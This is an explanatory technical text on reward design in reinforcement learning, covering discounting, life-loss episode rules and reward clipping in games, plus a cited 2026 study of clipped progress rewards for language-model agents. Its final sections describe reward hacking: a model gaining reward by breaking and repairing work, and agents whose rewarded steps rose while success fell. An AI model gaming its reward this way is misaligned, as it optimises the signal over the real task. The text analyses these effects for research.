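Discounting makes a long game worth little more than a short one. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per decision and can survive for 10,000 decisions. With γ = 0.99, the 9,500 points it would earn after the 500th decision add only 0.66 to its discounted return, so it should give them all up for 1 extra point now. At 15 decisions per second, the 500th decision comes after about 33 seconds.

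Discounting can just as easily make the loss of a life negligible. If the game continues with another life, the agent resumes scoring at once, and the lost life doesn't affect reward until the game ends earlier than it otherwise would have. Ending the training episode when a life is lost makes the effect immediate, because the target for that step then includes no future value.

Suppose an agent has three lives, earns 1 point per decision, and can make each life last 1,000 decisions. It can also take 20 points immediately, but doing so ends its current life.

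| | Take 20 points and lose the life | Play on |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 2,020 | 3,000 |
| Return, γ = 0.99, game continues | 119 | 100 |
| Return, γ = 0.99, episode ends with the life | 20 | 100 |

With discounting alone, the agent should take the 20 points, and it finishes the game with 980 fewer points than if it had played on. If losing a life also ends the episode, the agent should play on. This rule moves the training objective further from the game's own structure, but it leads to a higher score here because it offsets the discounting. Without discounting, the rule would make no difference in this example, because playing on would be better by 980 points with or without it.

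The rule does harm when something carries over from one life to the next. Suppose the quickest way to a new level is to lose a life, and the next life starts there with 5,000 easy points available. The sacrifice earns no reward in training, so the agent should learn to avoid it, even if it would be the best move in evaluation. The rule can also encourage deliberate deaths in a game that steadily takes points away. Dying stops the losses in training, but in evaluation they resume with the next life.

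Even with unclipped rewards, an agent may thus be unusually cautious or reckless because of the episode setting. Comparisons of clipped and raw rewards need to use the same γ and the same treatment of lost lives.

### Measuring the difference

Researchers can measure how far the training reward departs from the game score without training new agents if they have several different policies to compare.

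1. Collect policies trained on clipped and on raw rewards, including saved networks from different stages of training. Simple scripted policies can fill in strategies that no agent learned.
2. Let each policy play many complete games under the same conditions. At every decision, record the raw reward before any wrapper changes it, the clipped reward, and whether the player lost a life.
3. For each policy, calculate the average game score, the discounted raw return and the discounted clipped return. The record of lost lives also makes it possible to calculate returns that stop at the first lost life.
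4. Compare every pair of policies and list those that two measures rank in opposite orders.

The table shows the calculation for four policies in an invented game of at most 400 decisions, with γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Game score | Raw return | Clipped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points every 4 decisions | 1,000 | 242 | 24.2 |
| 200 points every 40 decisions | 2,000 | 401 | 2.0 |
| 1,500 points at decision 10, then game over | 1,500 | 1,370 | 0.91 |
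| 5,000 points at decision 400 | 5,000 | 91 | 0.02 |

The four policies form six pairs. Discounting changes the order of four pairs between the game score and the raw return, and clipping changes the order of three between the raw and clipped returns. Five pairs are ordered differently by the game score and the clipped return. The two effects do not add up because clipping can undo a reversal caused by discounting. For example, the policy that earns 200 points at a time beats the one that earns 1,500 points early by game score, loses to it by raw return, and beats it again by clipped return. Time Pilot may be a real case of this.

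The number of reversals does not measure how many points are lost to them. The policy with the highest clipped return scores 1,000 points, 4,000 fewer than the best available policy. The policy with the highest raw return scores 1,500, so removing clipping but keeping γ = 0.99 would recover only 500 of the 4,000 points.

Some apparent reversals will be due to chance. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 points and each of two policies plays 100 games, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 141 points, so a 100-point difference would be weak evidence of a reversal. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs whose true returns differ by less than a chosen amount, which would also exclude reversals too small to matter.

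The result depends heavily on which policies are compared. Clipping may look harmless in Ms. Pac-Man if all the policies come from agents that were trained on clipped rewards and never learned to hunt ghosts. Comparing raw and clipped rewards step by step can't replace comparing policies, because the two rewards are positively correlated even in games where clipping does great damage.

The same records help identify failures of learning. If an agent trained on raw rewards also earns a higher clipped return than the agent trained on clipped rewards, the second agent has not maximized its own training reward, and its low score is at least partly a learning problem.

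### Rescaled and clipped rewards for language models

Rewards are changed in similar ways when training language models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train language models on tasks such as shopping in a simulated online store. They build on GiGPO, a method that compares the rewards from several attempts at the same task. The standard version subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

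Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its value after this division is 2.65. If four succeed, each has a value of 1. The division preserves the order within each group but changes how much each task influences the shared network, much as Pop-Art does with games. In the published GiGPO results that Chen and colleagues cite, success rates without the division were 2.4 percentage points higher in the store for both model sizes and 0.6 points lower on household tasks. All these differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties.

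Chen and colleagues also add a reward for progress. They rate progress from 0 to 1 according to which requirements the model has met, and give less credit for work that depends on an uncorrected mistake. The reward for each turn is the change in this rating, which they clip to between −0.3 and 0.3 in most runs. Clipping can let the model gain reward by undoing and redoing work, because the rewards may no longer add up to the final rating.

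The paper gives the example of a task with three steps, each depending on the one before. The figures below follow from its formula if the model has completed all three steps and then makes a mistake in the first.

| Event | Progress afterward | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the first step | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Mistake repaired | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| First step completed again | 1 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
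| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The model ends where it started and has gained 0.3 in reward, so Chen and colleagues do not claim that their clipped reward preserves the optimal policy. In their recorded data, clipping changed the reward on 0.4% to 5.2% of turns. In three training runs totaling 57,600 attempts, the models made a mistake and then repaired it in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts, with no upward trend. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added, so the models apparently did not learn to exploit it.

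Clipping may have lowered performance even though it was rare. In the simulated store, the smaller model succeeded on 63.0% of tasks with the limit of 0.3 and 67.7% without effective clipping. GiGPO with no progress reward succeeded on 65.9%. The size of the difference is uncertain because Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same tasks they used to report the results.

An earlier experiment on household tasks rewarded progress but never penalized setbacks. Between the first and second halves of training, rewarded steps per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%.
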